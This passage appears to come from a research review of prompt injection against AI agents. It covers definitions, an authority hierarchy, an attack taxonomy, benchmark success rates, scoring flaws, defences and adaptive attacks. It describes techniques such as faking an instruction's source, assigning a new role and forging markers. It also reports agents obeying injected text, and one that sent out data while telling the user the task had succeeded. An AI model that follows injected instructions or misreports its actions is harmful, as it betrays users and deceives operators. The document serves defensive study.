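In every row, the expected relation is that the model still gives an acceptable answer and does nothing else requested in the comment. The first two comments are distractors. The second is closer to prompt injection because chat models learn to answer questions wherever they appear. It can also make the model waste effort without changing its answer. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* therefore counts a model as distracted if its reasoning spends any tokens on solving an inserted puzzle, unless the model clearly recognises the puzzle as a distraction.

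Only the last comment addresses the model, so only that one is an attempted injection. The attempt succeeds if the model adds the greeting.

The third comment shows why the border can be hard to see in practice. Suppose an agent with email access read "tell your neighbours" and wrote to everyone on Mill Lane. The agent would have treated a stranger's words as an instruction, which is the same mistake as in a successful injection, even though no attacker was involved.

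*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of mistake with a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each item gives the model one task to do on a document, such as translating it. The document also contains three harmless leftovers that look like instructions, such as an editor's note or a formatting hint. The model passes only if it completes the task in the right format and acts on none of the leftovers.

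Larger models did worse. When the Qwen3 models answered without reasoning first, the pass rate was 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models do more to infer a document's structure and so mistakenly treat its notes as requests. Some failures may also be reasonable readings of the task, since a person asked to polish a document might well follow an editor's note in it. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5%.

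Grammar doesn't settle every case either. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a set of texts for testing injection detectors, includes attacks in which its annotators found no explicit instruction. In the Mill Lane example, a comment could state false hours for the water interruption. A model could repeat them as fact even if it never followed instructions in data, so testers should count such cases separately.

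### The inert version as a control

Any inserted text can change a model's behavior, so comparing a page containing an injection with a clean page overstates the effect of the instruction. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks with the clean page, 84% with an inert comment added, and 70% with a comment containing an instruction. The injection lowers the completion rate by 20 points, but 6 of those come from the presence of a comment and the other 14 from the instruction.

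The control matters less for the attack success rate when the attacker wants something unusual. A model almost never ends an answer about water pipes with a particular greeting unless instructed to. But if the injected instruction is to recommend a certain hotel, the tester needs to know how often the model would recommend that hotel without the instruction.

As with hard negatives, the control should be as long as the text being tested. For *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made harmless copies of attack emails by removing the injected instructions. The channel and the surrounding text stayed the same, but the copies were shorter because the model was told not to replace what it removed, and it could even return an empty message. A detector trained on such pairs might partly learn to use length to identify attacks. WAInjectBench matches its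 harmless texts to the attacks by type, using comments, emails, image captions and interface text for both.

### The formal definition

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Zhan and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the indirect form, in which an attacker hides the instruction in content that an agent reads. They credit Liu and colleagues (2024) with a formal account of such attacks, which *SearchInject* (2026) summarises as a conflict between the application's objective and an injected one.

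Damianakis and Psounis build on both in PIAtlas, the classification of injections that their survey proposes. They write the context as *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is the data. The attacker chooses a text *x* of *k* tokens, and *T*(*C*, *x*) is the context after the splice. The injection is direct if *x* goes into *u* and indirect if it goes into *d*. Let *R* be the model's response and *O* the attacker's objective. A fixed judge decides whether *R* achieves *O* in violation of the system prompt or the user's intent. The success probability of one text is

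*p*(*x*) = Pr[judge(*R*, *O*) = true], with *R* drawn from the model's responses to *T*(*C*, *x*)

The attacker looks for the text with the highest probability:

sup *p*(*x*), over all *x* in *Vᵏ*

Here *Vᵏ* is the set of all sequences of *k* tokens, and "sup" means the highest value any of them reaches. Damianakis and Psounis fix the length at exactly *k*. If the attacker can use at most *k* tokens, "sup" is the highest value over all lengths up to *k*.

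This definition includes all four settings of the splice. *T* fixes the channel and position, *k* is the length, and *x* is the content. The formula assumes that the text has reached the context, which isn't guaranteed when a search engine chooses what the model reads. *SearchInject* therefore records separately whether a planted page gets into the context and whether the model carries out the injected task.

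Most tests report the average of *p*(*x*) over a list of texts, and this average can be far below the highest value. If 98 texts out of 100 never work and the other two work 90% of the time, the average is 1.8%, but an attacker who knows which two to use succeeds 90% of the time.

### Who may instruct the model

Whether an instruction is an injection depends on its author's authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the documents of several AI companies in six tiers.

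| Authority | Text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Hard rules and safety training from the company that trained the model |
| Full | The platform's system prompt |
| High | The operator's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's message |
| Low or none | The model's earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, uploaded files, messages from other agents, and text quoted by the user |

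By default, text from a lower tier, however official it sounds, must not override an instruction from a higher one. The tiers aren't a formal standard, and companies differ on where they rank a model's own earlier replies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, but someone with authority can delegate it to them. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. Under the spec, a model should ignore instructions in tool outputs if they are clearly unrelated to the task, follow them if they are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask first if they might be intended but could have serious side effects.

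Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator lets a customer's saved preferences affect only the style of the replies. The preferences include instructions to use a closing phrase and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should use the phrase but refuse free shipping, even though both instructions are in the same quoted text.

A filter that removes every instruction from the data would therefore break some legitimate tasks. *PISanitizer* (2025), which describes such a filter, examined 13 cases from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. In 11 of them, the data contained harmless instructions that the agent needed to complete the task.

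### Injection and jailbreak

A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. An injection uses untrusted text to override the instructions of an operator or user. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be either or both:

- Making a shop's support assistant recommend a competitor is only an injection. The model has no general rule against naming that competitor.
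- Using a fictional story to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no operator's instruction to override.
- Hiding a request for forbidden content in a document that a user wants summarised is both.

The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters when testers choose a benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis classify 20 of the 24 attack templates in one agent benchmark as jailbreaks, so a high score on it would be weak evidence of resistance to injection. Ye and colleagues draw the line differently, counting a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates a role with more authority.

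### Six parts of an injected text

The classes in PIAtlas come from a simplified account in which a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction. Each decision depends on one part of the text, and an attacker can change that part without changing the request. Damianakis and Psounis measured how often attackers use each part in two sets of templates, 4,663 from existing benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to mislead a simulated email assistant.

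| Part of the text | What the model has to decide | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Is this an instruction, and does it outrank the others? | 99% | 99% |
| Apparent source | Who wrote it? | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility | What do the words mean? | 5% | 69% |
| Reason to comply | Is there a good reason to do it? | 29% | 67% |
| Situation | In what role or setting is the model acting? | 14% | 4% |
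| Form of the response | What must the answer look like? | 8% | 12% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one text can use several parts. Contestants faced active defences and could adapt to them, which probably explains why they changed the apparent source and legibility so much more often. The figures come from one competition and show what contestants tried, not what worked.

Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks commonly used to test defences cover only two to four of the six classes, so a defence that scores well on one benchmark may never have been tested against the other classes. They recommend stating which classes each benchmark covers.

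The classification is a working hypothesis. As a check, Damianakis and Psounis went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. However, they decided themselves what belonged in the scheme, and they set aside 709 categories that described something else, such as the attacker's goal. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the templates, and its labels closely matched those that one author gave to a sample of 300 without seeing the model's choices.

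Their full corpus combines 20 public datasets and contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions. It includes entries from two competitions, of which only about 2% achieved their objective. That low rate doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts by one person aren't independent, because some contestants were surely more skilled than others and anyone who found a weakness could use it again.

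### Do small edits stay within one type of attack?

Damianakis and Psounis tested part of their conjecture that small edits rarely change how an attack is built. They embedded the benchmark templates and sorted them into 33 clusters without using the labels for how each attack is built. If attacks built the same way have similar embeddings, the clusters should match the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.36 with an ordinary embedding and 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how a text was built instead of what it asked for. When they grouped the templates by source benchmark instead, agreement with the labels was 0.40.

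This is moderate support at best. Within a single benchmark, two templates with the same techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques. Across benchmarks, templates with the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, less often than random pairs (15%). The clusters therefore reflect each benchmark's usual wording as well as how its attacks are built.

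The test also didn't involve editing any attacks. A more direct test would apply a paraphrase operator to known injections, then check which classes the results belong to and whether they still work. PIAtlas lists rewording as one technique in the legibility class, so a heavy paraphrase could change an attack's class by definition. The conjecture therefore makes more sense for light edits.

Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume the conjecture is right and start from several injections in each class, with fewer variants of each.

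### Can the confusion be removed?

Security specialists disagree about whether better models could stop confusing data with instructions, or whether operators can only limit the damage. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for limiting the damage in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the centre in December 2025. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper that outsiders can trick into misusing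 its powers, and advises operators to restrict those powers. For example, a model that reads email from strangers shouldn't have tools that the operator wouldn't give to strangers.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data together. One step of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

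½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. With a distance of 0.98, even the best method of telling them apart would be wrong 1% of the time.

The formula is standard, so the argument depends on whether the representations overlap. They clearly do for single words, since "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and on a web page. Pant and colleagues assume but don't prove that the later representations, which also reflect the surrounding text, overlap too. The probes of Ye and colleagues suggest that these overlap in current models, but don't show that they must in every future model.

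Pant and colleagues also set a very strict standard, requiring a model to make exactly the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory for any two inputs with the same meaning, even if one is encoded. A model that couldn't decode the input would fail this standard without giving an attacker any advantage. They argue in part that finite training can't guarantee the same behaviour across infinitely many encodings. That is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but it doesn't show that every such model has a weakness that an attacker could use.

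Their theorem does not rule out other designs, and Pant and colleagues list three. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, or have a separate program approve each action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes similar designs, and also training models to respect labels on each part of the context. This narrows the disagreement. The case for containment is strong for today's models, but whether the confusion can be removed depends mostly on designs that few people use.

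Reliable labels for the source of each sentence would stop an attacker from posing as the user, but the model would still have to decide which instructions the user had authorized it to follow. For example, a coding agent that knows who supplied a project's instruction file must still judge whether the user would want it to follow a line telling it to delete old files.

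## How often does spliced text redirect current agents, and what lowers the rate?

In tests from 2026, injected text redirected agents in 0.2% to more than 40% of attempts, depending on the model, the channel and how the testers counted. Warnings in the prompt cut the rate by about three quarters in a test on small models, and training models to resist injections cut it by more than half. Nearly all the evidence on defences comes from fixed attacks, so it doesn't show how an agent would fare against an attacker who had studied its defences.

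### Agents at a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run one shell command at a time. The 40 tasks include fixing bugs, setting up software and writing documentation. In each attacked run, the researchers planted one of 56 instructions in something the agent might read, such as a file, a file name or a program's output. Each was meant to make the agent leak data, tamper with files, raise someone's privileges, disable a safeguard or install untrusted software.

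GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did or decided to do. A program also checked each run for concrete traces, such as a changed credential. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, the injections' average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the program. The table gives percentages for six of the models, with task completion as scored by the judge.

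| Model | Redirected (judge) | Redirected (program) | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 62.5 | 42.5 |

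Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending cap cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness. The next lowest rate was 8.4%, for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano.

GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in about a quarter of its runs and still completed 94.3% of the users' tasks. It often carried out the instruction as if it were a normal step in the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the injection.

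Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its task completion rate fell by 22.4 percentage points under attack, although the judge found it redirected in only 8.4% of runs. Even if every redirected run also failed the user's task, redirection would explain less than half of the drop. The presence of extra text may explain some of the rest, but INFUSE has no inert version of its attacks to measure that effect.

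The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is unreliable on single runs. Three people labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts, and it missed 24 of the 60 in which they agreed that the agent had complied. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases. On a broader sample of 2,996 runs, the judge flagged 19.5%, while a majority of three model judges, which matched the human labels much better, flagged 17.6%. Its misses and false alarms therefore seem to roughly cancel out on average. The program also makes mistakes, for example when an agent downloads something for reasons unrelated to the attack and the download happens to match a sign of it.

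Success rates varied even more between tasks than between models, from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Security tasks were not reliably safer, and one had a rate of 49.1%. Models that took more steps on clean tasks were generally easier to redirect (correlation about 0.50), but within a single model, longer runs were no more vulnerable than shorter ones. This suggests the correlation reflects some other difference between the models rather than the number of steps.

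The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 attacks that had worked before in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models and tasks. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. The commercial agents may be safer, but two other causes probably contribute. Some attacks might have failed on a second try even in the original software, since the researchers chose them for having worked once. GPT-4o-mini also completed at most about a fifth of its tasks in the commercial agents, so it may often have failed before it reached the injection.

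INFUSE's average also includes several old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none of the leading models of late 2026. INFUSE is better evidence about what makes injections succeed than about how often the best current agents fail.

### When a chat message arrives as the user's

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to a user's files and accounts. The agent ran on a real server with live test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. An attack counted as successful only if the injected text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. The table gives success rates in percent, with the last row calculated from the others.

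| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email (50) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local documents (50) | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Links to code (4) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All channels (169) | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
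| All except group chat (154) | 1.9 | 8.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 22.7 |

Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it put group members' messages into the context with the user's role marker, so a stranger's request reached the model labeled as the user's. Tool outputs had their own marker. The attack worked even when the sender had never connected to the agent and couldn't message it privately.

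Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, so most of its measured risk comes from how the software marks group chat messages. Changing the marker would probably help, but experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a genuine tool marker only slightly reduces the authority a model gives to text that reads like a user's message.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the channel, because the wording changed too. The chat messages stated the attacker's request directly, while the emails, documents and tutorials disguised it in ten different ways. A tester could isolate the marker's effect by sending the same message twice, once with each marker. The samples were also small. Each model had only four cases with links to code, and even no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

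### Text that the agent never reaches

In the 20 scenarios tested in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 60% of the time when they were in the first tool output and never when they were in the fourth or fifth.

| Tool output with the injection | Agent followed it | Agent read it but didn't follow it | Agent never reached it |
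|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the decline comes from agents that finished before they reached the injection. Every task needed only three tools, so agents would not normally reach the last two positions. Among agents that reached the injection, 12 of 18 (67%) followed it in the first tool output and 4 of 7 (57%) in the second, which is no real difference with so few cases. The experiment mainly measures whether agents reach the injection, although the paper calls depth the dominant risk factor. An agent on a longer task could well read the third tool output every time.

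Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the injections in the same test. It resisted some of them, but it also called fewer tools and so encountered fewer injections.

Wording may matter as much as position. When the injection was in the first output, its success rate ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for text that assigned the model a new role. The paper reports no significant difference, but it compared each wording only with one that claimed authority, which succeeded 60% of the time. Comparing the two extremes directly (5 of 20 against 15 of 20) gives *p* ≈ 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for choosing the largest of six possible comparisons.

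### One attempt and a hundred

Some newer models do much better on at least one benchmark. The benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July 2026. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Mythos 5 in 2.6%, and Opus 4.8 in 5.5%. The best model from a developer other than Anthropic, Muse Spark, was at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, hardly better than its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

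Anthropic published these results in its system card, or test report, for Opus 5, so it is reporting that its own model came first, though on another company's benchmark. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older Gray Swan result in which the measured rates were far from what this formula predicts. The table compares the two.

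| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rates are lower because some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the cases and succeed 10% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, which would give 99.4% over 100 independent attempts, but the actual rate cannot exceed 50%. Whenever success rates differ between cases, applying the formula to the average overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts.

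A real attacker might learn from each failure and succeed more often than the formula predicts. The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. An agent that reads 1,000 attacked pages, each with a 0.2% chance of success, will follow two injections on average.

The Opus 4.5 test used particularly strong attacks, so its rates shouldn't be compared with those of Opus 5 as a measure of progress.

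The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test, no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and it applies to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. In LivePI, the software around Opus 4.6 let through every attack by group chat.

### Attacks that never happened

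Errors in a test can also produce a rate that has little to do with how agents behave. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an injection benchmark and found several such errors.

The most damaging scoring error was to count an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up some suppliers in a database, and a planted comment tells it to copy the suppliers' bank details from the same database. The agent has to query the database to do its job, so this rule counts it as compromised even if it ignores the comment. A correct rule depends on the arguments of the call, such as which columns the agent requested or where it sent the results.

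Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs under both rules. Under the loose rule, 56 runs (21.7%) counted as successes, compared with three (1.2%) under the strict rule. The runs came from GPT-5.6-terra and Llama 3.1 8B, some with defences and some without, so the 1.2% isn't either model's success rate without defences.

The benchmark also failed to deliver most of its attacks. It inserted an injection only if a description of the data source matched one of four fixed phrases, and 39 of the 43 attacks didn't match. The program ran these anyway and counted each one as an attack. The agent saw the test environment's default text instead, so the supposedly varied set of attacks was mostly one crude injection repeated.

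Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B had a reported success rate of 62.8% on the original benchmark. In Shaw's corrected version, the model read the injection in 41 of 43 attacks and followed none. Shaw changed both the attacks and the scoring, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each error contributed. Shaw also warns that the new attacks are subtle and that the model might still follow cruder ones.

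Other errors can make an agent look safe or make a defence seem to block more legitimate work than it does. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten simple tests of whether it could call a tool. An agent that can't act will never carry out an attack, so Shaw treats its attack success rate as unmeasurable, not as zero. The old benchmark also counted failures caused by a missing file as legitimate work blocked by a defence. Even an agent with no defence had a high rate of these "false rejections", which by definition only a defence can cause.

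Before running each test, Shaw's version checks that the place for the injection exists, that the user's task leads the agent to read it, and that the available tools could achieve the attacker's goal. INFUSE might benefit from a similar check, since 972 of its recorded runs contain no call to a model. Shaw's version also saves every tool call so that others can rescore the results.

### Warnings, markers and rewriting

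Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks, which they chose because undefended agents did badly on them. They used five small or inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B. These are the average success rates, as scored by the model judge.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Warnings in the prompt | 14.3% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 25.7% |
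| Rewriting untrusted text first | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard (classifier) | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 44.0% |

The warnings put the user's task in brackets and tell the model to follow only what is inside them. A reminder repeats the rule after every tool output, so the rule comes after any instruction injected there. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the brackets and how much from the reminders.

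Markers label each piece of text with its source, such as a file or terminal output, and add a line telling the model not to obey instructions inside that text. They lowered the attack success rate on all five models. An attacker who knows the markers could forge them, as with role markers, so an application should use unpredictable ones.

Rewriting uses the paraphrase operator as a defence. Before the agent sees a document, a model restates it as neutral information and removes anything that sounds like a command, leaving code, file paths and numbers unchanged. This lowered the attack success rate by 16.3 points on average, but raised it by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. If the average gives each model equal weight, the rate on the other three must have fallen by an average of about 30 points.

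Two things could explain the mixed results. The rewriter was the same model as the agent, so it could misread an injection in the same way. A rewrite can also turn a command into a statement of fact that a helpful model might still act on. For example, if the Mill Lane comment told the model to end its answer with a greeting, the neutral version might be "Answers about the notice end with a greeting."

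All of these defences can make an agent less useful. Warnings lowered the share of tasks that Gemma 3 12B completed by 16.9 points, and markers lowered it by 18.3. For GPT-4o-mini, markers lowered task completion by 3.6 points, but warnings raised it by 8.6. Warnings raised task completion by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, perhaps because it stopped working on the attacker's instructions.

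Some of these differences may be due to the choice of tasks. For four of the five models, warnings, markers and rewriting were tested on only seven of the ten tasks, and some undefended baselines covered different cases. Small differences in the table, such as the two-point gap between rewriting and the classifiers, therefore mean little.

More seriously, the defended agents ran only on attacked tasks. Most documents contain no attack, so an operator mainly needs to know how much a defence impairs ordinary work. For example, a rule to ignore every instruction in a file also blocks legitimate ones, such as a project's guidelines for coding agents.

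### Classifiers

A classifier can screen incoming text or proposed actions and block those it flags as attacks. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are classifiers designed mainly to screen chat for harmful content. With either one in place, about 44% of the attacks in INFUSE's comparison of defences still succeeded, compared with 58.2% with no defence. An instruction to change a version number or add a line to a settings file is harmful only because of who gives it, so a filter that looks for harmful content has little to detect.

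Checking the agent's actions against the user's request addresses this more directly. Shaw had a second model review each tool call this way. On GPT-5.6-terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded both with and without the reviewer. Adding the reviewer raised the share of legitimate tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5%, and it blocked 6% of legitimate calls. If blocks were independent, an agent making 20 legitimate calls in a task would have a 71% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.94²⁰).

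The experiment can't show whether the reviewer works because there was only one successful attack to prevent. Shaw calculates that detecting even a drop from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition. As models improve, tests need many more attacks to tell two defences apart, because fewer attacks succeed.

In that one attack, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the requested task had succeeded, so an operator can't rely on the agent to report a problem.

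### Training models to separate instructions from data

A developer can also train a model to treat instructions and data differently. StruQ, a 2025 method, trains a model on prompts that keep the two in separate marked sections. Meta SecAlign, released the same year, is a pair of Llama models trained to resist injections.

Nguyen and colleagues compared both SecAlign models with the ordinary versions on the same 400 combinations of attack and task. Training lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model had the lower rate after training, even though its rate was higher before. Both drops were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

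This is the best-controlled result for any defence in INFUSE, because the trained and untrained models faced identical cases. However, it covers only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the training made the models less useful. At a rate of 7.8%, an attacker who can try repeatedly also still has a good chance of succeeding.

### Limiting what the data can trigger

The defences described so far depend on a model recognising an attack. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and restricts what can happen when it is.

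CaMeL, a design from 2025, derives its rules from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. In the Mill Lane example, the request would become a short program that opens the notice, extracts the day and hours, and writes one sentence. A separate, quarantined model reads the notice and can only return values to that program. If the notice contained a request to email the whole street, the agent wouldn't do it, because the program has no step that sends email. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so it can stop private data from going to an address found in a web page.

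CaMeL doesn't protect the values themselves, so false hours from a comment could still end up in the answer. It is also better suited to tasks whose steps follow from the request than to tasks in which the agent has to read something before it knows what to do next.

INFUSE includes a simplified version of CaMeL and an adaptation of Progent, a system that lets an agent use only the tools a task needs. Neither clearly reduced attack success on any of five models. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, an increase that Nguyen and colleagues don't explain. The defences also sharply reduced GPT-4o-mini's task completion, from 54.0% without a defence to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style rules and 17.0% with Progent.

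These results are weak evidence against either design. The agents in INFUSE write free-form shell commands, which are hard to sort into safe and unsafe, and the simplified CaMeL lacked the separate program and quarantined model. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. The judge counts an agent as compromised if the injection influenced its decisions, so an agent that attempted the attack could count as compromised even if the defence blocked the command.

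A defence of this type did much better on LivePI, which counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter for suspicious phrases with fixed rules that allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person for review. On GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls.

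But Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules to protect the resources in their test, such as the wallet and the firewall settings, and they do not claim that the rules give general protection. The zero also depends on counting every call sent for review as a prevented attack, which assumes the reviewer would refuse it.

Shaw tested a simpler restriction that offers the agent only the tools its task seems to require. It prevented the one successful attack on GPT-5.6-terra without causing more legitimate tasks to fail. On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of failed legitimate tasks rose from one to two out of 12.

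### Attackers who adapt

INFUSE, LivePI, the depth study and Shaw's tests all used attacks that were fixed in advance, so their results don't show what would happen if an attacker learned about a defence and changed the text to get around it. In LivePI, the defenders also had the advantage of knowing the attacks.

Earlier work gives reason to expect much worse results. Shaw cites *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), in which attacks tailored to eight defences succeeded more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extended the finding to more defences against injections and jailbreaks.

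Human attackers can adapt as they go. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a large public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into agents. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, more than 8,000 attacks worked across 41 scenarios, and attacks succeeded against all 13 models, including leading ones with defences in place. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures because they don't include the number of failed attempts.

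Some developers now test against adaptive attacks before release. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes such tests for agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web.

An adaptive attacker would probably gain least against a design like CaMeL, which completes its program before the untrusted text arrives. Rewording an injection can help it get past a warning, a classifier or a trained model, because each of these responds to the text, but it can't add an email step to a finished program. The attacker would have to find a mistake in the rules, or a harmful result that the permitted steps could already produce.

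## Can the worst case within a token limit be found or ruled out?

A search can find variants that make a model fail, but finding none doesn't show that none exist. Ruling out failures requires either a proof or a test of every permitted variant. Existing proofs mostly cover classifiers and safety filters, and they hold only for small changes.

### Average, sampled worst and true worst

For a given question, a user with a typical wording can expect the average result over all permitted variants. The true worst is the lowest of these results. Testers can rarely run every variant, so they report a sampled worst, the lowest result among the variants they tried. The sampled worst is never lower than the true worst and may be higher. Romanou and colleagues tried only a few edits per group, so the losses they report for each group's most damaging edit are sampled worsts.

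The gap matters most when failures are rare. Take the 20-word request with five replaced words and its 15.9 million variants. Suppose one variant in 100,000 makes the model fail, or about 159 in total. A tester who runs 1,000 random variants has about a 1% chance of hitting one of them. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the variants fail, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. That limit still allows nearly 48,000 failing variants, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

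A tester can find the true worst case only by running every variant, as with the 54 orders of ten constraints, and repeating each one if the model's answers vary.

### Searching with few attempts

Unlike random sampling, a greedy search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. In a common version for attacking classifiers, a program deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in its verdict falls. Starting with the word that caused the largest fall, it tries each replacement, keeps the one that lowers confidence most, and moves to the next word in the ranking until the verdict changes. For the 20-word request with four synonyms per word, ranking the words takes 20 attempts and replacing five of them takes another 20.

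A greedy search never revisits its choices, so if two replacements change the verdict only in combination and neither has any effect alone, it may never try them together. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several of the best variants at each step and extending all of them, but it can still miss a failure whose first step looks unpromising.

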